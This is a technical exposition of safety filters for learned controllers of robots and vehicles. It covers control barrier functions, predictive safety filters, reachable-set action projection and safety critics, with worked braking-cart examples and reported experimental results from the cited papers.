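Limits on the action are a common reason. In one application, Ames and colleagues keep a small wheeled robot a fixed time gap $\tau$ behind another robot, using the barrier $h=D-\tau v$, where $D$ is the distance between them. If an engineer used the same formula for the cart and the wall, with a gap of one second, the edge of the region at 8 m/s would be 8 m from the wall. There the condition is $-v-a\ge 0$, so the cart would have to brake at 8 m/s², twice its limit. This barrier is valid for the cart only up to 4 m/s.

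Ames and colleagues describe a general way to respect such limits. The engineer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as swerving or braking hard, and defines $h$ as the smallest margin the system would reach while performing it. For the cart, the manoeuvre is full braking, the margin is the distance to the wall, and $h$ is exactly $d-v^2/8$.

For most machines, no such formula exists. The filter would have to simulate the manoeuvre from the current state and estimate how the result changes with each state variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. An optimisation program can instead search for a polynomial $h$, but only if the dynamics are polynomial too.

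According to Yun and colleagues, constructing and verifying an explicit barrier scales poorly with the number of state variables, and the result is often too conservative. They simulate a learned backup policy over a limited time instead. They tested this method on systems with up to ten state variables, assuming known dynamics.

A second difficulty is that many safety signals respond to the action only after a delay. If the cart's barrier were the distance itself, $h=d$, its rate of change would be $-v$. This does not contain the action, so the constraint would give the same result for safe and unsafe actions. Ames and colleagues say that most safety constraints in robotics have this problem. Force changes speed, which then changes position, so the force appears only in the second derivative of the position.

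Their remedy, the exponential control barrier function, applies the barrier condition repeatedly until the action appears. For the cart, one starts with $h_1=\dot h+p_1h$ and then requires $\dot h_1+p_2h_1\ge 0$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are positive rates. With $h=d$ this becomes

$$a \;\le\; p_1p_2\,d-(p_1+p_2)\,v.$$

If both rates are 1 per second, the cart at 10 m and 8 m/s must brake at 6 m/s², although 4 m/s² is enough to stop it. The method makes the action appear in the constraint but does not account for the brakes' limits, so the engineer still has to choose rates that fit both the brakes and the starting states.

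Conflicting constraints are a third obstacle. If a truck is close behind the cart, the barrier for the wall may require braking of at least 3 m/s² while the barrier for the truck allows at most 1 m/s². No braking rate satisfies both, so a filter that combines two individually valid barriers may have no valid action.

It is possible to merge several barriers into one. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, use a smooth version of the minimum,

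$$\tilde h=-\frac1b\log\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-b h_j},$$

which is never larger than the smallest $h_j$ and falls short of it by at most $(\log M)/b$. For two barriers and $b=5$, the difference is at most 0.14. The merged barrier needs only one constraint, so the closed-form solution applies again. But merging cannot create a safe action between the truck and the wall, and the engineer has to check that the merged function is itself valid.

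### Slack variables

If the quadratic program has no solution, the filter has no action to execute. A slack variable $\delta$ prevents this by allowing a constraint to give way at a price. With slack in the barrier constraint, the cart's filter solves

$$\min_{a,\;\delta\ge0}\;\big(a-\pi(s)\big)^2+p\,\delta^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge-\kappa h-\delta,\quad -4\le a\le4,$$

where the weight $p$ sets the price. At 10 m and 9 m/s, the barrier alone needs slightly more braking than the cart has. If $p$ is large enough, the program with slack selects full braking, the right action in that irrecoverable state, and uses a slack of 0.125 m/s.

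The guarantee is lost, because the inequality that kept $h$ above zero no longer has to hold. The program also uses slack when it does not need any. At 10 m and 8 m/s, the barrier requires braking of 3 m/s², which the cart can achieve. If the policy proposes to coast and $p=1$, the optimal solution is to brake at only 2.4 m/s² and cover the shortfall with slack. With $p=10$, it brakes at 2.93 m/s². Increasing $p$ further brings the braking closer to 3 m/s², but it never reaches that value.

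Ames and colleagues instead put slack only in a second condition, which their program combines with the barrier to drive the system towards its goal. When the two conflict, the system stays safe but makes less progress. The slack does not help if the barrier conflicts with the limits on the action or with another barrier.

### Filters that get stuck

A barrier filter keeps the system inside the safe region but does not ensure that it reaches its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that the filter can create unwanted equilibria, states in which the system comes to rest. These are asymptotically stable, meaning that the system returns to them after a small push. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found other effects. Even if the unfiltered controller reaches its goal from every starting point,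 the filtered system can fall into a limit cycle, a motion that repeats forever, or move away without bound.

A filter can trap a robot short of its goal. Suppose the action sets the robot's velocity in a plane. The goal is at the origin, and a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m is centred 3 m to the right of the goal. The robot is touching the far side of the obstacle, 4 m from the goal, and the controller proposes to move straight left. The filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, which is all of it, so the robot stops.

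Whether the robot stays at the resting point depends on the controller. If the controller moves it directly towards the goal, a small sideways push is enough for it to slide around the obstacle. If the controller corrects vertical errors more strongly than horizontal ones, the vertical correction pulls the robot back towards the resting point, while the curve of the obstacle tends to carry it away. In this geometry, the pull back is stronger if the vertical correction is more than four times as strong as the horizontal one. The robot then returns to the resting point after every small push and never reaches its goal, although it never violates the barrier.

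To reduce such traps, Chen and colleagues tune the controller and the filter together, adjusting the controller's gains, the barrier's rate constant and a weighting that determines which safe action counts as the closest. In each round, they simulate the filtered system from 512 starting points and calculate a penalty based on its distance from the goal, both along the way and at the end. They change the parameters to lower this penalty, using updates that keep the unfiltered controller stable.

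The method was tested on three planar problems with a robot whose action sets its velocity. In the first, the robot had to stay inside a disc. The initial filter created two unwanted equilibria, one of them stable, and tuning removed both. The second had a single round obstacle. A linear controller always has at least one unwanted equilibrium in this case, but tuning replaced a stable one with an unstable one. The third had five elliptical obstacles in a box, and the initial filter created three stable unwanted equilibria. After tuning, only unstable ones remained, and the robot reached its goal from every sampled starting point.

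These systems are simple, and because the trajectories start only from sampled points, a small trap could exist elsewhere. The tuning method also assumes linear dynamics and a linear controller. Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work, so the results do not show that the same tuning would free a learned policy from such traps on a real vehicle.

### ShieldNN

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar et al., 2020) presents a filter that corrects a car's steering to keep it away from a stationary round obstacle. The filter is based on the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, both rolling without sliding sideways. The model contains lengths, angles and speeds, but no masses, forces or friction.

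The state consists of the distance $r$ to the obstacle's centre, the speed $v$, and an angle $\xi$ that describes where the car points. The angle is $\pi$ if the car faces the obstacle directly and 0 if it faces directly away. The equations are

$$\dot r=v\cos(\xi-\beta),\qquad \dot\xi=-\frac{v}{r}\sin(\xi-\beta)-\frac{v}{\ell_r}\sin\beta,\qquad \dot v=a.$$

Here $\beta$ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre moves. It depends on the steering angle $\delta_f$ through

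$$\tan\beta=\frac{\ell_r}{\ell_f+\ell_r}\tan\delta_f,$$

where $\ell_f$ and $\ell_r$ are the distances from the car's centre to its front and rear axles.

A car that faces the obstacle needs more room than one that is driving away, because it has to turn first. The barrier expresses this as

$$h=\frac{\sigma\cos(\xi/2)+1-\sigma}{\bar r}-\frac1r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the radius the car must never enter and $\sigma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much extra room the car needs when it faces the obstacle. Ferlez and colleagues used $\bar r=4$ m and $\sigma=0.48$. The smallest permitted distance is then 4 m for a car facing away and $4/0.52\approx7.7$ m for a car facing the obstacle.

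Speed does not appear in $h$. In the kinematic model, the path depends only on the steering, so a car that has room to turn at walking pace has room at any speed. The filter therefore corrects the steering and leaves the throttle to the policy.

The steering angle enters the equations through sines and cosines, so the barrier condition is not linear in it and a quadratic program does not apply. Ferlez and colleagues worked out the range of safe steering for each heading $\xi$. They proved that steering that is safe at the edge of the region is also safe further out at the same heading, so the range depends only on $\xi$. The filter leaves the proposed steering unchanged if it is within the range, and otherwise moves it to a safe value near the end of the range.

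A small neural network with piecewise-linear units stores these ranges. It needs no training data, because a program constructs it from straight lines that touch the curved boundary of the safe range. A separate program first verifies that the range has the expected shape and is never empty. It evaluates the relevant functions on a grid and uses their slopes to rule out a change of sign between grid points. If the result is inconclusive, it repeats the check on a grid ten times finer.

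This verification allows a practical radius. Ferlez and colleagues also proved by hand that a valid barrier exists for every such vehicle if the radius is large enough, but for their car, the formula from that proof requires a radius of more than 10.5 m.

The tests used the driving simulator CARLA. The car followed a curved road with stationary pedestrians as obstacles, and a learned policy controlled the throttle and steering. The table gives the share of 200 test episodes in which the car hit a pedestrian. For the rows marked "shifted", Ferlez and colleagues randomly moved the pedestrians from their training positions.

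| Policy trained with | Pedestrians | Hit rate without filter | Hit rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | As in training setup | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| No obstacles | Shifted | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| Obstacles | As in training setup | 8.5% | 0% |
| Obstacles | Shifted | 34% | 0% |

The filter also let the cars get further. The policy that had never seen an obstacle completed an average of 8% of the route without the filter and 99% with it. On a new road, after 500 more training episodes, cars with the filter hit nobody.

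A third policy had three collisions while training with the filter active. Ferlez and colleagues report the training length as 6,000 episodes in one place and 60,000 in another. Their proof rules out collisions, and they attribute those that remained to differences between the bicycle model and CARLA's simulated car.

The simulator made collisions easier to avoid by giving the car the pedestrians' exact positions. The filter also had a wide margin, since it was set to keep pedestrians at least 4 m from the car's centre and a collision could happen only within 2.3 m. The extra 1.7 m could absorb a good deal of model error, so a low collision rate does not show that the model was accurate.

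The barrier also covered only the obstacle, not the edges of the road. After 6,000 training episodes, the policy trained with the filter hit the kerb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for the policy trained with obstacles but no filter. Steering away from a pedestrian made the car more likely to leave its lane.

### Testing the bicycle model

Ferlez and colleagues call the bicycle model a good approximation for four-wheeled vehicles. A short calculation shows where the approximation stops working. In the model, a car with wheelbase $L$ and steering angle $\delta_f$ drives in a circle of radius $L/\tan\delta_f$, measured at the rear axle, whatever its speed. Driving in this circle requires a lateral acceleration of

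$$a_{\text{lat}}=\frac{v^2\tan\delta_f}{L}.$$

With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering angle of 0.1 rad, about 6 degrees, the circle has a radius of 27 m. At 10 m/s the car needs 3.7 m/s² of lateral acceleration, which ordinary tyres can supply. At 20 m/s it needs 14.9 m/s², but the tyres reach only roughly 9 or 10 m/s² on dry asphalt, so a real car would slide and follow a wider curve than the model predicts.

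The ShieldNN filter depends on much sharper turns. If the car is at the edge of the safe region and faces the obstacle, the barrier condition reduces to

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\bar r}\left(\frac1{r}+\frac1{\ell_r}\right)\sin\beta\;\ge\;\frac{\cos\beta}{r^2},$$

with $r\approx7.7$ m. The speed has cancelled out. Ferlez and colleagues set $\ell_f=\ell_r=2$ m, so $\tan\beta$ must be at least 0.447, which means turning the front wheels by about 42 degrees out of a possible 45. The policies in CARLA aimed for speeds up to 40 km/h. At that speed, the model implies a lateral acceleration of about 25 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can supply.

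The proof is correct for the bicycle model, but a real car could not carry out this correction. The filter would need a lower speed limit or a barrier that accounts for speed and tyre grip.

### A racing filter with tyre forces

Cars on a race track operate close to the limit of their tyres' grip. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that keeps a human driver on the track. The filter's single-track model also merges the left and right wheels, but it calculates the tyre forces. It has eight state variables, including the car's speed, rate of rotation and sideways slip.

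The sideways force of a tyre grows with its slip until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on how much force the tyre already uses for braking or accelerating:

$$F_{y,\max}=\sqrt{(\mu F_z)^2-\zeta F_x^2}.$$

Here $\mu F_z$ is the total friction available, $F_x$ is the force along the car's length, and $\zeta=0.99$ keeps the calculation numerically stable. If a tyre can supply 5,000 N in total and uses 3,000 N for braking, about 4,000 N remain for turning. A filter that uses this model has to slow the car before the turn, because braking hard in the turn uses grip that the car needs for steering.

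The model's actions are the rates of change of the steering angle and motor torque. The steering angle becomes part of the state, so the system is control-affine even though the tyre forces are highly non-linear. This filter can therefore use a quadratic program, unlike ShieldNN.

No simple formula gives a barrier for this car. Dallas and colleagues based it on how close the car would come to the track edge over a few seconds under the best possible control. The work needed to calculate this exactly grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so they trained a neural network to approximate it. They made the rate constant an extra input to the network so that they could adjust it for the experiments.

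The network has to be accurate near the boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable states, but random samples rarely fall there. Dallas and colleagues generate states on this boundary using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that optimal trajectories must satisfy. They first find points where the car touches the edge of the track while moving parallel to it. From each point, they solve the resulting equations backwards in time to find the states from which the car only just stays on the track.

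The same procedure works for the cart. The trajectory that barely avoids a crash ends at the wall with zero speed. Under full braking, the cart's speed $t$ seconds before it stops is $4t$, and its distance from the wall is $2t^2$. Eliminating $t$ gives $d=v^2/8$, which is the edge of the stopping-distance barrier.

In the smaller of Dallas and colleagues' two networks, with a short training run, this sampling reduced the failure rate from 66% to 30% compared with uniform sampling near the track edge. In the larger network, it reduced the rate from 50% to 45%. Longer training narrowed the gap, and the failure rate fell to 8%. At that rate the learned function is still not a verified barrier, so the theorem about staying inside the safe region does not apply to it. Dallas and colleagues could not calculate the exact region, so they judged the shape of the learned region against a larger trained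 network.

The filter was then tested on a real car on an oval track with turns of 12 m radius. It slowed the car from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s on entering the turns. Taking a 12 m turn at 13.5 m/s would require a lateral acceleration of 15.2 m/s², while 9.7 m/s requires 7.8 m/s², which ordinary tyres can provide. The car stayed on the track throughout. When one turn was simulated with the driver's own inputs, the car left the track. The filter took about 3 ms to run.

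Dallas and colleagues criticise standard barrier filters as myopic because they use only the present state and its rate of change. The quadratic program in the racing filter also uses only these, but its barrier function $h$ already includes the outcome of the next few seconds, much as the cart's barrier includes the outcome of an emergency stop.

### Changing the vehicle

An engineer only has to replace the braking limit of 4 m/s² in $h$ to use the cart's filter on another cart. ShieldNN's network depends on the distances to the axles, the largest steering angle and the safety radius, and its proof also uses the top speed. For another car, an engineer therefore has to repeat the verification and then construct a new network.

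The old barrier may be invalid. A van with a 6 m wheelbase ($\ell_f=\ell_r=3$ m) and the same 45-degree steering limit can only reach $\tan\beta=0.5$. If it faces the obstacle from 7.7 m, the condition requires $\tan\beta\ge0.61$, so no steering angle satisfies the constraint, and the engineer has to find a different $\sigma$ or a larger radius. The original 4 m vehicle would also fail if its front wheels turned by at most 35 degrees, since $\tan\beta$ would then reach only 0.35, below the required 0.447.

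The racing filter depends on the car's mass, resistance to rotation, axle positions, tyres and actuator speed. If any of these changes, so does the region from which the car can stay on the track, and the network needs retraining on new boundary trajectories. The state also includes the car's position along the oval, so a track with different turns would require retraining even for the same car.

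A different kind of machine needs different equations. A truck with a trailer has an additional variable, the angle between the cab and the trailer, and the trailer can cut a corner that the cab clears. An engineer would have to write new dynamics, or learn them from data as some barrier filters do, then find a new $h$ and show that it is valid within the truck's steering and braking limits.

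## Filters that predict several steps ahead

An engineer who uses a barrier function has to work out, before the machine runs, which states are recoverable. A predictive safety filter does this while the machine is running. At every step, it searches for a sequence of actions that starts with the proposed action and brings the machine to a state where it can stay safe. If it finds one, it executes the proposed action. The method comes from model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, executes only the first action and then plans again.

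### The predictive safety filter

Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger introduced the idea in 2018 for linear systems without disturbances. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, state it for any known dynamics $s'=f(s,a)$. From the current state $s$, the filter solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \|a_0-\pi(s)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad
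\begin{aligned}
&s_0=s,\quad s_{i+1}=f(s_i,a_i),\\
&s_i\in\mathcal S,\quad a_i\in\mathcal A \quad (i=0,\dots,N-1),\\
&s_N\in\mathcal S_f.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $N$ is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. The set $\mathcal S$ contains the states that satisfy the constraints, and $\mathcal A$ contains the actions the machine can carry out. The last line requires the plan to end in the terminal safe set $\mathcal S_f$, where a known backup policy can keep the machine safe forever. The objective includes only the first action, so later actions may be as abrupt as the machine allows.

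For the cart, let a plan have 30 steps of 0.1 s, and let the terminal set contain every state in which the cart is standing still and has not hit the wall. The backup policy in these states is to do nothing. Suppose the cart is 10 m from the wall, moving toward it at 8 m/s, and the policy proposes to coast. One valid plan is to coast for one step, brake fully for 20 steps and stand still for the other nine. The cart then stops 1.2 m from the wall, so the filter lets it coast.

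After two steps of coasting, the cart is 8.4 m from the wall. A third step would leave it 7.6 m away, but it needs 8 m to stop, so no valid plan starts with coasting any more. The filter brakes at about 2 m/s², the gentlest braking that still leaves enough room.

The horizon has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. The cart can lose at most 4 m/s in 10 steps, so at 8 m/s a filter with that horizon would find no plan, even with the wall 100 m away. A larger terminal set allows a shorter horizon. If it contained every recoverable state, one step would be enough, and the filter would perform the same action projection as in the first cart example. But the engineer would have to calculate the whole recoverable set in advance, as with a barrier function. Wabersich and Zeilinger's approach needs only a small terminal set, because the filter can work from any state where the search finds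 a plan that reaches that set.

### Why the filter always has a fallback

Suppose the filter has found a plan and executed its first action. At the next step, the remaining $N-1$ actions still lead to the terminal set. Adding one action from the backup policy, which keeps the machine inside that set, gives a complete plan of $N$ actions. By induction, a plan at one step guarantees a plan at every later step. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility. For the cart, the filter drops the coasting step from the old plan and adds another step of standing still.

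The argument assumes that a plan exists at the start and that the backup policy respects the action limits and keeps the machine in the terminal set. It also assumes that the machine arrives exactly where the model predicted and that the constraints don't change in an unforeseen way. If a pedestrian steps in front of the cart, for example, the cart may hit them by following the old plan.

When the solver fails to find a new plan, the controller in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) executes the next action of the old plan and adds the safe controller to its end. It repeats this until the solver succeeds.

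Old plans can enlarge the terminal set too. Wabersich and colleagues prove that any weighted average of states on earlier plans is also safe if the dynamics are linear and the constraints convex. For example, a cart 8 m from the wall and moving at 8 m/s can stop in time by braking at 4 m/s², and a cart at rest at the wall can stay there by doing nothing. Halfway between, at 4 m and 4 m/s, the averaged action is to brake at 2 m/s², which stops the cart after exactly 4 m.

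### Tightening the constraints

A real machine never arrives exactly where the model predicts. If the engineer can bound the prediction error, the filter can tighten the constraints on the plan so that the machine stays safe even when it deviates from the plan.

Suppose the model misjudges the cart's position by at most $w=1$ cm per step. A correcting controller compares the cart with the plan and removes 20% of any deviation at each step. In this simplified picture, the largest possible deviation after $i$ steps is

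$$m_i = w\left(1+0.8+\dots+0.8^{\,i-1}\right)=w\,\frac{1-0.8^{\,i}}{0.2}.$$

With the correcting controller, the actual position at step $i$ deviates from the planned one by at most $m_i$, which is 1 cm after one step, 1.8 cm after two and 2.44 cm after three, and never exceeds 5 cm. The filter therefore requires the planned position at step $i$ to be at least $m_i$ from the wall. Without the controller, the deviation could reach 30 cm by the end of a 30-step plan.

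The fallback argument still works because the margins grow along the horizon. Suppose the cart is 1 cm from its planned position after one step. If it follows the rest of the old plan, the correcting controller reduces this deviation to $0.8^{\,i}$ cm after $i$ more steps. The old plan had a margin of $m_{i+1}$ at that point. Subtracting the deviation leaves $m_{i+1}-0.8^{\,i}w=m_i$, which is the margin a new plan needs. The terminal set needs a similar margin.

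All these margins are proportional to $w$, so increasing the error per step from 2 cm to 20 cm increases the largest margin from 10 cm to 1 m. A less accurate model therefore leaves fewer valid plans, so the filter corrects more actions and, if the error is large enough, finds no plan. The correcting controller also uses part of the action range, so the plan cannot use the full braking force.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) applies a filter of this kind to the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. The method assumes that the difference between the model and the real drone always stays within a known bound. In the experiments, the team softened the state constraints so that the solver had a solution at every step, which made the real flights possible. The filter can then permit violations of those constraints, as with a slack variable in a barrier program.

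### The probabilistic version

If the noise has no bound, as with a normal distribution, no finite margin covers every deviation. Wabersich and colleagues therefore require the machine to satisfy its constraints at each step only with a chosen probability.

Bayesian regression fits a linear dynamics model, $s'=As+Ba$, to recorded data. It gives a best estimate of the coefficients and a range of other plausible values. The bound on the model error is the largest gap between the predictions of the best estimate and those of any plausible model, over a chosen range of states and actions.

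They use this bound to calculate a region that contains the deviation due to model error, and the noise distribution to calculate a second region that contains the deviation due to noise. Together the two regions form a tube around the plan. If each region is correct with 99% probability, the machine is inside the tube at any given step with at least 98% probability. More data narrows the range of plausible coefficients, so the tube shrinks and the policy has more freedom.

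This filter applies the full width of the tube at every step of the plan, instead of a margin that grows. It also starts each new plan from the state $\bar s$ that the previous plan predicted for this moment, not from the measured state $s$. It then executes

$$a_{\text{exec}}=\bar a+K(s-\bar s),$$

where $\bar a$ is the first action of the new plan and the matrix $K$ sets how strongly the correcting controller reacts. A large random push moves the machine but leaves $\bar s$ where it was, so the fallback plan remains valid. The filter chooses $\bar a$ to bring the executed action as close as possible to the policy's proposal.

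The team tested this filter on a simulated car with six state variables. The car had to follow a winding path while staying within 1 m of the centre of a narrow road. The filter planned 30 steps, or 3 seconds, ahead and used a probability level of 98%. Its model came from 30 seconds of recorded driving. The terminal set consisted of states in which the car drives straight along the centre of the road at constant speed. A learning algorithm adjusted the controller after each episode of 60 steps.

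The tube reduced the permitted distance from the centre from 1 m to 0.87 m. It reduced the permitted acceleration much more. The car could brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², but the plans could use only 4.97 and 0.44 m/s².

The filter kept the car on the road in all of the first 30 episodes, whereas the car left the road in many of them without it. The filter corrected the controller during the first episode and intervened much less after 30 episodes, though Wabersich and colleagues illustrate this with two example episodes and do not count the interventions. Over 100 repetitions, learning was slightly slower with the filter, and the final controller performed slightly worse on average.

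The 98% guarantee applies to each step, not to a whole episode. If violations were independent and occurred in 2% of steps, only about 30% of 60-step episodes would be free of them. The simulated car did far better, which suggests the tube was wider than necessary. The guarantee also assumes a linear system. The Bayesian calculation covers uncertainty about the coefficients of a linear model, but the simulated car is non-linear, so the model's error could exceed the calculated bound.

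### Projection with reachable sets

For a non-linear system, it is often difficult to account for noise while searching for a plan. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski et al., 2022) describes a filter that calculates the effects of noise first. The filter finds every state the machine could reach within the horizon, for every available action and every disturbance within known bounds. It then projects the proposed action onto the actions that cannot lead to an unsafe region.

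The calculation must track which action leads to which state. Kochdumper and colleagues do this by describing the reachable states with a polynomial zonotope. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding several fixed arrows, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Two arrows in a plane produce a parallelogram, and more arrows produce shapes with more sides. In a polynomial zonotope, an arrow can also be multiplied by a power of a factor or by a product of several factors, so the shape can have curved edges and hollows.

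Consider a small robot that drives in a straight line for one second. Its speed can be anything from 1 to 3 m/s, and its heading can be up to 0.2 rad to either side. The speed can be written as $2+\alpha_1$ and the heading as $0.2\alpha_2$, where both factors lie between −1 and 1. The robot then ends up about $2+\alpha_1$ metres ahead and

$$(2+\alpha_1)\times 0.2\,\alpha_2 \;=\; 0.4\,\alpha_2+0.2\,\alpha_1\alpha_2$$

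metres to the left. The reachable set is a fan, 0.4 m wide at the lowest speed and 1.2 m wide at the highest. No ordinary zonotope has this shape, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The product $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ creates the fan.

Now suppose there is a wall 0.3 m to the robot's left, and noise can push the robot sideways by up to 5 cm. The robot avoids the wall if

$$0.4\,\alpha_2+0.2\,\alpha_1\alpha_2+0.05\;\le\;0.3.$$

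This constraint involves only the action. At 1 m/s, every heading satisfies it. If the policy proposes 3 m/s and a heading of 0.2 rad to the left, the robot could end up 0.65 m to the left, well past the wall. The closest safe speed and heading are about 2.9 m/s and about 0.086 rad.

A complete filter repeats this for every short interval within the horizon and every obstacle that the reachable set touches. To avoid a box-shaped obstacle, the robot has to stay beyond at least one of its sides. The solver has to choose a side for each such constraint, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can take only whole values. These programs can take very long to solve. Kochdumper and colleagues reduce the solving time by enclosing the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one, which makes the constraints linear. The filter then rejects some safe actions but still accepts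 no unsafe ones.

### Reachable sets on drones and cars

One experiment used a simulated quadrotor that moved only in a vertical plane. It had six state variables and two actions, the thrusts of its rotors. The quadrotor had to follow a path that passed through a forbidden region. The filter predicted 0.5 s ahead, replanned every 0.02 s and took an average of 4 ms to find the closest safe action.

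Kochdumper and colleagues trained one policy with the filter, one without any safety measure and one with a penalty for violations. The first two converged after 400,000 training steps, while the policy with the penalty needed 2 million. Only the policy trained with the filter never broke a constraint during training. After training, the penalised policy still flew the quadrotor into the forbidden region. Adding the filter to the policy trained without any safety measure kept the quadrotor out of that region, but it flew less smoothly than under the policy trained with the filter.

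In a second experiment, a quadrotor with ten state variables flew through 100 tunnels filled with randomly placed boxes. Kochdumper and colleagues compared their filter with an earlier one that also uses reachable sets but looks for a safe action by random sampling. Both filters corrected the policy at 5,078 of 5,760 steps, or 88%. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with the new filter and 1.22 m/s with the earlier one. Both filters planned the quadrotor's path with a simplified model, and a low-level controller followed that path.

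The team also tested the filter in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The policy collided in 10 of them without the filter and in none with it. The filter also raised the rate at which the car reached its goal from 95.35% to 96.25%. To allow for other drivers' decisions, the filter treated every place they could reach under the traffic rules as an obstacle.

Finally, a small real racecar with a laser scanner drove towards a goal with an obstacle in the way. It hit the obstacle without the filter but reached the goal when the filter was on. The team set the bounds on noise and measurement error so that the model covered the behaviour in recorded drives. The car drove at no more than 0.5 m/s, so it moved at most about 7 cm in the 0.14 s that an average correction took.

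The basic method guarantees safety only up to the end of the horizon, so if the horizon is short, its corrections can come too late, as the linear layer's can. To guarantee safety beyond the horizon, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest either requiring every plan to end in a safe stop, which is a kind of terminal set, or adding a failsafe planner that takes over when the filter finds no safe action.

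### Reducing the computation at each step

A predictive filter solves a large optimization problem at every step. For the simulated car of Wabersich and colleagues, it chooses 60 numbers, two for each of 30 steps. The filter of Yun and colleagues chooses only the present action. It simulates a fixed backup policy from the current state and calculates how the simulated path would change if the state changed slightly. This turns each safety condition along the path into a linear constraint on the present action, so the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program.

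The backup policy has two parts. Near a steady state, such as hovering, a linear controller keeps the machine inside a small region that the designers have proved safe. Everywhere else, a learned policy steers the machine towards that region. During training, this policy receives a reward of $\beta^n$ if it arrives safely after $n$ steps and nothing if it fails, where $\beta$ is slightly below 1. With $\beta=0.99$, the reward is 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.37 after 100, so the policy learns to recover quickly. The designers don't have to prove that the learned policy works everywhere, because the simulation shows whether it works from the present state.

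A better backup policy gives the main policy more freedom. In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that rose above a 3 m ceiling. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one, and from 69% compared with 36% close to the ceiling. The average position error fell from 1.34 m to 0.59 m, and the quadrotor never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test episodes.

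The table compares computing times. The times for the filter of Kochdumper and colleagues cover only the search for the closest safe action, because much of the computation of reachable sets took place beforehand.

| System | Filter | State variables | Average time per decision | Hardware | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real racecar | Kochdumper and colleagues | 5 | 140 ms | On-board processor | Known equations, bounded noise |
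| Simulated traffic | Kochdumper and colleagues | 4 | 43 ms | Four-core processor | Known equations, bounded noise |
| Simulated planar quadrotor | Kochdumper and colleagues | 6 | 4 ms | Four-core processor | Known equations, bounded noise |
| Simulated unicycle | Yun and colleagues | 3 | 0.34 ms | Graphics processor | Known equations, no noise |
| Simulated quadrotor | Yun and colleagues | 10 | 0.62 ms | Graphics processor | Known equations, no noise |

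The number of state variables does not explain these times. The planar quadrotor has more state variables than the racecar, but its safe region is convex, so the solver does not have to choose a side for each obstacle. The hardware also differs, and the filter of Yun and colleagues solves an easier problem because it ignores noise. Adding two walls to its quadrotor test increased the number of constraints from 110 to 312 but raised the time per decision only from 0.62 to 0.82 ms. Most of the computing time goes into earlier training, which took almost 13 hours for the quadrotor's main policy.

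Yun and colleagues need a numerical solver to handle so many constraints. *SAFTER* (2026) presents a filter that also relies on a backup trajectory but calculates the correction with a formula. Its guarantee covers the backup trajectory only at selected future times, so the designer has to place those times close enough together to catch any violation between them.

The search can also happen entirely in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) use a predictive-control model offline to calculate the set of safe state-action pairs. During training and operation, the filter only has to project each proposed action onto this set. They tested the filter on a real non-linear machine with one degree of freedom, where exploration stayed safe and the policy converged.

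This approach suits machines with few state variables. A machine with one degree of freedom has two, position and speed, and a grid with 100 values for each contains 10,000 states. A grid with 100 values per variable for a quadrotor with ten state variables would contain $10^{20}$ states.

Filters that tighten their constraints face a similar problem. According to *Robust MPC for Large-scale Linear Systems* (2025), all existing methods of predictive control that allow for disturbances were limited to small systems, mainly because they require calculating offline a set that the disturbed system never leaves. Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis*, report a method that handles a four-legged robot with 61 state variables and a humanoid with 75. It takes 34 ms on average on a graphics processor and had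 no safety violations in their tests. They use it to control the robots directly rather than to correct a learned policy, but a predictive filter solves much the same problem.

Even with faster computation, a predictive filter still needs a dynamics model. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* that these filters have been hard to scale because they rely on hand-derived equations or on Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions to data. They propose a model made of several neural networks instead.

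## Safety critics

A predictive filter runs its dynamics model many steps ahead each time it checks an action. A safety critic moves this work into training. The layer can then check an action with a single pass through a neural network, and it blocks the action if the estimated risk is above a threshold.

### The recursion

A critic can learn about distant failures from records of single steps, because the risk now depends on the risk one step later. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, label each state 1 if it is a failure and 0 otherwise, and end the episode at the first failure. Their critic then satisfies

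$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure,}\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there.

In a simple example, a walking robot can be steady, wobbling, tipping or fallen. A tipping robot falls at the next step with probability 0.5. A wobbling robot starts to tip with probability 0.4. If a steady robot speeds up, it starts to wobble with probability 0.5. In every other case, the robot stays upright until the episode ends. The safety critic's values can be calculated by working backwards from the fall.

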